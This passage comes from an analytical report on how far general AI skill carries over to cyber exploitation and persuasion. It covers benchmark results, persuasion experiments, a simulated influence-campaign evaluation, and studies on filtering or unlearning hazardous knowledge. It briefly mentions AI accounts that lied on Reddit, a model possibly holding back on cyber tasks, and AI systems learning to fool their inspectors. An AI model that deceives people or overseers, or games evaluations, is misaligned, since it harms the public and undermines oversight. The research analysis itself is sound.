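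The share of the gap that a model closes also shrinks as the reference model improves. Measured against Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 closed 24 percent of the gap in OSS-Fuzz top scores, 49 percent for Firefox and 44 percent for ExploitBench. Forecasters can't assume that another model would close the same shares.

### Epoch AI's independent reading

In June 2026, before Opus 5 existed, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on the Mythos models. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploit development was clear. Its analysis was independent, although many of the scores came from the companies that built the models.

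Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined, and raised four false alarms. A startup called AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

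If older and weaker models were already good at finding flaws, Opus 5's near-match with Mythos 5 is weaker evidence of carry-over, because the skill may not be very demanding. I would put more weight on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 5 on the same task. Recognising a flaw in code already picked out for inspection is easier than searching a whole project for one.

### What each view would have forecast

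Suppose a forecaster in July 2026 knew that Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 at coding and office work, and that Anthropic had kept Opus 5 away from cyber tasks. On the general view, models equally good at hard work should be about equally good at hacking, so Opus 5 should close the whole gap with Mythos 5 on every test. On the local view, Opus 5 should gain only where hacking closely resembles software work. Finding flaws is a lot like reviewing code, so the forecaster might predict that Opus 5 would close 50 percent of the gap there and 10 percent elsewhere. On the shared-skills view, skill should carry over almost fully to finding flaws (perhaps 90 percent of the gap), mostly to long operations (perhaps 70 percent), and only a little to full exploits (perhaps 30 percent).

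| Measure | Actual | General | Local | Shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any score | 99% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top scores | 31% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 55% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 75% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| CyScenarioBench: solve rate | 41% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Average miss, in points | | 40 | 42 | 22 |

The shared-skills view predicted the results best by a wide margin, and the other two are too close to rank. But these forecasts are rough, and anyone choosing them now already knows the results. Guessing 50 percent for every test would have missed by only 21 points. The shared-skills forecast was far too low for ExploitBench and far too high for CyScenarioBench, although AISI's ranges agree better with the view's prediction for long operations.

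It best explains the results on OSS-Fuzz, where one model nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell far short at fully exploiting them. Both tasks used the same software, so subject matter can't explain the contrast, and the general view gives no reason to expect it. A ceiling on the flaw-finding score might account for some of it.

The most dangerous mistake was to underestimate the model, as the local view did. A developer who relied on that view would have expected Opus 5 to remain a poor exploit writer because nobody had trained it to be a good one, but full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. The general view overestimated the model, which is a safer mistake. Defenders of the general view can reply that Anthropic's tests gave Opus 5 no time to study and practise first. Evaluators could give it that time and see whether it still completes only 60 percent of the Firefox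 attempts in which it gains register control.

Knowing how Anthropic trained the Mythos models could change these scores more than another benchmark would. If Mythos Preview had no practice at hacking, then general training alone can produce an excellent exploit writer, which would be strong evidence for the general view and very hard to explain under the local view. If it did have practice, Opus 5's weakness in the last stage of exploitation is roughly what we would expect under both the local and shared-skills views.

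## How far general skill has carried over to persuasion

Persuasion has little subject matter in common with software repair, but pretraining includes a great deal of human argument. Much of a model's later training also rewards human approval, by having people compare two answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. Approving of an answer is different from being persuaded by it, but both depend on what people find clear and credible. A model could therefore become persuasive with very little far transfer.

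The training experiments described earlier didn't include persuasion, so the evidence comes from models that differ in size, post-training or instructions.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare those an AI tried to persuade with a control group:

persuasive effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

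The control group may get no message, or may chat with an AI about something neutral. If the treatment group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. That could mean everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

Other experiments measure actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a payment. To compare AI and human persuaders, researchers randomly assign each listener to one or the other.

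None of these measures shows whether the persuader was honest. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work.

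### Larger models and single messages

For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. They surveyed 25,982 adults, who read an AI's message, a human-written one or none before giving an opinion. The researchers did not train any of the models to persuade, so any persuasive skill they had came from pretraining or general post-training.

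A model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

change in effect ≈ 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

Making a model ten times larger therefore adds about 2.9 points, whether it starts at one billion parameters or ten billion. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns. The two strongest commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

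Larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they more reliably wrote messages that were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers controlled for scores on these three qualities, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon. General ability apparently helped until a model could write a competent short argument, and helped little after that. But a message of about 200 words may be too short for a more skilled persuader to show an advantage.

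### Scale, targeted training and instructions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used conversations averaging nine minutes instead of single messages. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5, so a limit on how persuasive written messages could be would not have limited the models' persuasiveness overall.

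To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same training in ordinary conversation. They also tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. In one, models imitated about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. In the other, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

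| Change | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, same chat training | +1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model, with open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Asking for facts and evidence, not just persuasion | +2.29 |
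| Using personal data about the listener | +0.43 |

The reward model raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much computation to train. Someone who can't afford a frontier model could therefore make up much of the difference with targeted training. The method helped commercial models less, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose from.

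The largest gain came from OpenAI's own update to GPT-4o, which is hard to classify because OpenAI hasn't published its training methods. If OpenAI was only trying to make the model more useful, general post-training increased persuasion more than the study's overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. But if the update relied heavily on human approval, the model was trained on something already close to persuasion.

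Persuasiveness mostly rose with the number of factual claims. When asked for evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have increased persuasion, because telling another model to invent information produced no significant gain. Using personal data increased persuasion by less than half a point, which matters for proposals to keep AI from modelling people.

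Studies disagree about whether asking a model to provide information makes it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall benefit, although the request helped Claude Sonnet 4, the most persuasive model tested. The newer models in that study outperformed real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

### Contests with skilled persuaders

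*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with increasingly skilled people. In the first three of its four experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten British policies in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Listeners weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers and the top performers from a four-round tournament of 1,154 such workers. Another group was made up of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.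 In most groups, the best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Judging by the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report, the coached debaters made only four or five, so they matched the restricted AI with far fewer claims, perhaps because they were better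 at choosing what to say.

The models in these results were very persuasive, even though the researchers gave them only instructions based on earlier experiments and no targeted training. The results are weaker evidence of far transfer, because wide knowledge and fast writing, which pretraining supplies directly, could account for most of the AI's lead. They fit easily with the shared-skills view, but also with the local view, because the training text contains a lot of political argument.

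These experiments also show no sign of a jump like the one in Opus 5's exploit writing. The AI's average effect was about 13 or 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o in the 2025 study, although commercial models improved greatly at programming in between. The comparison is rough because the issues and instructions differed and the later average included GPT-4o.

### From surveys to the world

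The effects of AI persuasion aren't limited to the opinions people state in surveys, which they may not act on. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on 14,779 British adults using real petitions. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

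But the approaches that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Among eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most and produced the fewest signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

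A forecaster therefore can't assume that the model with the largest effect on opinions will also be best at getting people to act. The two may still be related, since with only 15 combinations the result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5.

The 2026 contest also measured donations. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, compared with 6.6 percent for the canvassers. This answers the objection that AI changes only opinions, but in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) reasonably doubts that giving away part of a pound is good evidence about larger decisions.

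A harder objection is that the researchers paid people for their attention. Few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, so a persuader inside a popular product would already have an audience, while an outside group would have to find one.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of large real-world effects than to the experiments. He ranks AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional. Weighting the evidence this way is sensible for predicting present harm, but the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about capability, because it could mean that few people have seriously tried or that those who did couldn't reach an audience.

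The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote, and a campaign could limit the fading by holding its conversations in the last week.

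Laboratory tests might also underestimate AI. Linch points out that contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran it on a Reddit debating forum, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. These are different measures, so the gap is hard to interpret. But the Reddit accounts lied freely, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. A real manipulator might well do the same, but an ethical experiment wouldn't allow it.

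### Running a campaign

Besides arguing persuasively, someone running an influence operation has to obtain accounts, keep them from being banned, maintain believable characters and adjust the message over several weeks. Anthropic tested for these abilities before releasing Claude Opus 5, using versions of its models that had less training to refuse harmful requests.

Each model ran a campaign on simulated social media platforms, with tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results. To open an account, it had to find a phone number and an email address. The platforms imposed bans and limits on posting, and the operator sometimes changed the objective halfway through. In one scenario the model tried to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate, and in the other it tried to inflame divisions between social groups. Each attempt was scored out of 32 for how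 well the model carried out the campaign. The scores below are medians of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, and that a real campaign would need substantial human direction at many steps. This isn't obvious from scores of 73 and 81 percent, and Anthropic doesn't give a passing score, so readers have to rely on its judgement. A model could score high overall and still have one weakness that would end a campaign, such as losing every account in the second week. But the need for human direction is limited reassurance, because a real operator could provide it.

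Opus 5 gained only 2.5 and 2 points over Opus 4.8, despite being much better at long programming and office tasks. The shared-skills view would have predicted larger gains, since a campaign also involves planning and recovering from setbacks. But the gains were about a quarter of the points Opus 4.8 had left to gain, and nobody knows how much real skill a point represents. With only eight attempts at each scenario, differences this small could also be partly luck. Mythos 5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on one scenario, so it would make no sense to calculate the share of the gap closed there, as was done for hacking.

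The test also can't show whether a campaign would change anyone's mind, because no real voters read the posts. A model could carry out every step well and still be ignored, or score badly because it manages accounts clumsily but write posts that real people share. The conversation experiments and the campaign test therefore measure different parts of the threat, and nobody has yet tested both parts together.

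### Hacking and persuasion as targets

Training a model specifically to hack is easier than training one specifically to persuade, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The change in a listener's answers from before a conversation to after it is a much noisier signal, because people change their answers for many reasons.

Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a developer wants to know whether one style of argument is a single point better than another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the number of conversations needed with each style is about

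2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300

At £12 an hour and 14 minutes per conversation, paying the listeners in both groups would cost about £35,000. That is expensive for a single comparison, but a company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations than this every day. If it could measure changes of opinion, or something correlated with them, noise would be much less of a problem.

Hacking is also easier to practise than persuasion, although a model can practise persuasion on other models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a three-billion-parameter model better at persuading the model it had practised on, and the improvement carried over to two other models. The trained model still didn't persuade as well as frontier models. These results don't establish whether it also became better at persuading people.

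A persuader's measured success can vary widely with the simulated listeners used to test it. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), one method of persuasion succeeded between 89 and 100 percent of the time on three existing benchmarks but only 37 percent of the time on a new one with more demanding listeners. A model trained on the easier listeners might learn little about persuading anyone who resists. Predicting success is also difficult. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) used three predictors as rewards, and the one that predicted whether a listener would agree to donate did not do significantly better than chance.

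These differences affect targeted training most, but they also affect carry-over, because programming gives a model little practice at working out why a listener wasn't persuaded. This would help explain why models argue well in a single conversation but have not improved at persuasion as fast as at writing exploits.

People's resistance to persuasion may also set a limit that has no close equivalent in hacking. Even an excellent argument leaves many people unmoved, whereas a working exploit can give an attacker complete control of a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best combination of model, training and instructions they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The effect also varies with the political setting. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition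 supporters in Canada and Poland, but only about four among Trump supporters in the United States, perhaps because Americans had firmer views of the candidates.

These results don't establish the limit of AI persuasion. The estimates come from short text conversations between strangers, mostly using arguments and facts that people already know how to use. Even with the expected ceiling on single messages, conversations had larger effects, and an AI that someone has trusted for a year might have larger effects still. Researchers have yet to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop listening.

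## Can a dangerous capability be left out or removed?

Some developers have tried to build a model that is strong in one domain and weak in a dangerous one. These attempts are a more direct test of whether the two capabilities can be separated than scores from models whose developers were mostly trying to improve everything.

A developer can try to leave out or remove a dangerous capability in four main ways. The simplest is to omit targeted training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, and hope that little of the capability carries over from other work. Another is to filter documents about the dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. A third, unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it no longer processes hazardous text properly but handles everything else as before. Finally, a developer can keep a capability low during post-training while other skills improve, perhaps by dropping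 the tasks that exercise it or penalising success at them. Teaching a model to refuse requests changes its propensity to use the capability but leaves the capability in place.

An attempt to leave out or remove a dangerous capability succeeds if the model meets three conditions. It must score low on the target domain, such as hacking, and still score low there after someone trains it further. It must also score as well on the source domain, such as programming, as an otherwise identical model that the developer left alone. Any one of these conditions is easy to meet by itself, since an untrained model is bad at hacking and an unmodified one is good at programming. The target score must also be low enough to be safe, because halving the hacking skill of a very strong model may leave it dangerous.

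### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

The researchers' filter had two stages. A language model compiled a list of telltale terms from papers on hazardous biology, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the documents in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96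 percent, because it kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with the biology questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 multiple-choice benchmark. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model could do well while knowing very little. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

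The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but kept some knowledge or test-taking skill. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They limit this claim to abilities outside biology and warn that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

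At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of data they removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They report this as a reduction of a third, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

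share of knowledge remaining = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

This is a sensible way to count, but it also means that two-thirds of the knowledge the filter targeted remained, and that the model had little of it to begin with. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Stricter filtering would have removed more, but it would also have weakened the model, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

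Chen and colleagues also found it hard to tell which documents matter. They used documents written by a language model to test six ways of recognising harmful text. The most accurate was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they added this method as a second check on the real pretraining data, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by how well it sorts examples, and may have to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

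Another limit of filtering is that it can remove facts from a model but leave the skill of reading a technical passage and applying it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model with a search engine could therefore get back some of what the filter removed. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model adds little danger. That is reasonable for a single fact in a single document, but less so for an agent that can find and combine a hundred such facts.

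### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Training data for biological models is easier to filter than training data for language models, because public databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. Evo 2 learns to predict DNA much as a language model learns to predict text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants.

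The omission seemed to weaken Evo 2's predictions without removing all the relevant information from the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a seven-billion-parameter version predicted the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people. The average correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements was 0.034, which is close to useless. But the paper also found that the model's internal representations already held useful information about these viruses. An evaluator who looked only at the model's outputs would have underestimated how much it had learned.

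It is also unclear how much of Evo 2's weakness came from the filter, because nobody has an unfiltered copy to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* and provide such a comparison for a different family of models. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test was again to rank the effects of mutations. The table shows how much the rankings' correlation with laboratory results improved from the smallest model to the largest.

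| Proteins tested | Gain without a filter | Gain with viral proteins removed | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The bottom row shows that the filter barely reduced performance in the source domain. The top row measures carry-over unusually cleanly. Larger models got better at viral proteins without having trained on any, and improved about a third as much as they would have with that training. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent. This version of the filter also left in some non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which may account for part of the gain.

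How much carried over depended on what the model had to predict. In the larger models, filtering worsened predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of whether its proteins stay stable. This fits the shared-skills view, since stability depends on chemistry that all proteins share. Most of the damage was to predictions for a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

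Maiwald and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and they cite two studies that found the same in language models of up to 1.8 and 5 billion parameters. The filtered models improved as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster. This is encouraging for filtering, because larger models might have closed the gap by working out what the filter had hidden. However, a filtered model could still become good enough to be dangerous while remaining far behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

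### Unlearning

The 2024 WMDP paper presented its benchmark as both a test and a target for unlearning, and introduced an unlearning method. The method retrained a model so that its internal activity became meaningless on hazardous text but stayed close to the original on harmless text.

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used as their main comparison with filtering, works in a similar way. Let *h* be the list of numbers that represents a passage at some layer of the network. The developer trains a small set of added parameters to satisfy two conditions:

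harmless text: *h*(after) ≈ *h*(before)

hazardous text: *h*(after) · *h*(before) ≈ 0

The second condition puts the new representation at right angles to the old one, so the information is no longer where later layers used to read it.

Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on the first two tests of success. Its effects on general ability were similarly small. It lowered multiple-choice scores further, but was slightly less effective when models had to rate each answer separately. Unlike filtering, it also made models worse at using hazardous information that a user gave them. Combining the two methods worked best.

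O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing true information with false. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, which is another sign that multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of what a model knows.

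Unlearning has a poor reputation among researchers who study it, mainly because it tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it. One common explanation is that training a finished model adds a thin layer of new behaviour over abilities that remain intact. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues still described such methods as vulnerable and easy to undo. They point to a newer approach, in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network during training and deletes that part before release. The developer can then keep the complete model for trusted users. If this works at scale, it would be good evidence that dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest, because the method requires that knowledge to be confined to parameters the model can do without.

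### Whether the removal lasts

Further training can sometimes restore what a developer has removed. Filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, at least in language models. O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as resistant to further training as methods applied after pretraining. Training the filtered models on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, didn't bring the hazardous knowledge back. But they concede that the resistance is modest in absolute terms, and the two studies of biological models found that filtering was not durable in those models. Wei and colleagues found that recovery extended readily to closely related viruses and much less to distant ones, as one would expect on the local view.

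How much it matters whether a removal lasts depends on who has the model's parameters. If they are public, anyone can retrain the model, so a removal that doesn't last gives little protection against a capable adversary. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers decides what further training takes place, so it has more reason to worry about bringing the capability back by accident than about an adversary retraining the model.

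### The Opus 4.7 experiment

All these studies removed knowledge, whereas Anthropic has tried to limit a skill. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It presented the same model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 at software engineering. It was therefore trying to improve the model in the source domain, software engineering, while reducing its ability in a closely related target domain, cyber.

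The coding scores below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The cyber scores come from Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Cybench is a set of security puzzles. The last column again gives the share of the gap closed, this time between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Share of gap closed |
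|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% | −11% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | over 70% | under 1% |
| Firefox: partial exploits only | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given | |

At first sight, the experiment worked. Opus 4.7 closed nearly half of the gap in coding but none of it on the two general cyber tests. If its CyberGym score had kept pace with coding, it would have been about 78 percent, five points higher than it was. The source score rose by 11 points.

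The Firefox results don't fit this reading. Opus 4.7 got partway to an exploit about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Full and partial exploits together come to 24 percent for Opus 4.6 and 46 percent for Opus 4.7, and the results given earlier show 69 percent for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic counted partial exploits the same way each time, the three models lie almost on a straight line, with no dip at Opus 4.7, where the company was trying to reduce this capability. Full exploits were very rare in Opus 4.7, but they had been just as rare in Opus 4.6, so there was little to reduce.

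Cybench can't show whether the experiment had any effect, because a model that already scores 96 percent has little room to improve. The main evidence is therefore CyberGym, where a model's score could stay flat for other reasons. Better coding might have added little to that skill, or the model might have held back on some tasks, which would be a change in propensity. Anthropic has not said what it did, how hard it tried or whether it trained a copy without the intervention. Without results from such a copy, nobody outside the company can tell how well Opus 4.7 would otherwise have scored.

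Anthropic found that its next model, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations when tested without safeguards, although it says it kept Opus 4.8 away from cyber tasks too. This hints that cyber skill usually rises with general ability. If so, it is more likely that Anthropic's efforts kept Opus 4.7 from improving on CyberGym. But Opus 4.8's improvement also suggests that the effect didn't last beyond one model.

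### Facts and skills

Facts are probably easier to remove than skills, because a particular fact about a pathogen appears in few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily infer it from the rest of the web. But a model can learn a skill like debugging from any text in which someone finds out why a program failed, and it learns more from being trained to repair software in post-training.

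Filtering training data is more likely to remove a specific fact than a general skill. If 200 documents contain a dangerous fact and a filter catches 99 percent of them, the two that remain may be too few for the model to learn from. If ten million documents teach debugging, the same filter leaves 100,000, and removing them all would make the model a poor programmer. A filter can search for a pathogen's name, but no list of terms identifies the documents that teach persistence or careful checking.

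O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why filtering worked on biology when other researchers had disappointing results from filtering toxic text. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. This distinction doesn't directly cover skills. Debugging, for example, resembles a propensity in that no small set of documents teaches it, but resembles knowledge in that a model can lack it.

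The results mostly agree with the distinction. Language models trained on filtered data lost facts about biology but could still use a passage that contained them. Protein models lost more of what is specific to viruses than of what viruses share with other living things. Opus 4.7's skills in the early stages of exploitation, which depend most on ordinary debugging, kept improving despite Anthropic's efforts to limit them.

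Chen and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain, because they were removing facts and two-thirds of the model's knowledge survived. Their filter may have been too lenient. Much of what WMDP tests may also follow from ordinary chemistry and biology, in which case even factual knowledge can be partly worked out from what the filter left in.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the researchers who removed facts mostly did it by filtering training data, while Anthropic hasn't said how it tried to reduce a skill. If Anthropic used another method, filtering may work better for both facts and skills. None of the filtering studies removed security material from the training data of a model that was meant to program well, so we can't tell from them whether filtering would reduce hacking ability as it did biology knowledge.

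Hacking would probably fall in between. Specialist exploitation techniques are fairly fact-like, because a limited number of people write about them in documents that a classifier could recognise, but reading code and working out why it fails are not. A filter might therefore produce a model that finds flaws well and exploits them badly, with a wider gap between the two than Opus 5 has. That would be worth having, but attackers would still have a good tool for finding flaws, and a model with access to the web could look up many of the missing techniques.

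Persuasion looks much harder to leave out. It requires few specialist facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text in which somebody argues a point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade largely by supplying many relevant claims, which is also what people want from a model that answers questions. A developer might remove some manipulative techniques, or knowledge of how to run fake accounts, but removing the ability to make a convincing case would probably also remove much of the model's ability to explain anything.

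## What each view implies for plans to build safe AI

Several proposals for safe AI aim to build a system that is extremely good at science or engineering but knows too little about people to deceive or manipulate them. This requires technical skill to be separable from knowledge of people, which is probably much harder to leave out of a model than knowledge of pathogens.

### Plans that leave people out

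The simplest of these plans is "STEM AI", which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then uses transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to check that the model doesn't represent anything unrelated to those problems. Without a detailed picture of human behaviour, the model should be much less able to trick its operators. It might still solve problems such as protein folding, and Hubinger thought the economic benefits could easily exceed those of any other form of advanced AI.

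Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, for the case against having AI model people. Its main argument is that audits are more reliable when the AI doesn't model people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and its operators first inspect its designs for some invented cities. A design that looks good to the inspectors is probably good if the AI knows nothing about people, but it may only look good if the AI has learned what people approve of.

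Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 20 percent of the AI's designs are good, and 90 percent of the good ones pass inspection. If 5 percent of the bad ones also pass, the chance that a design that passed is good is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 82 percent

If the AI models what inspectors like and half of its bad designs pass, the chance falls to 31 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem, because developers who keep rejecting flawed designs and rebuilding the system will gradually select for systems that fool them. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure on a system that models its inspectors directly.

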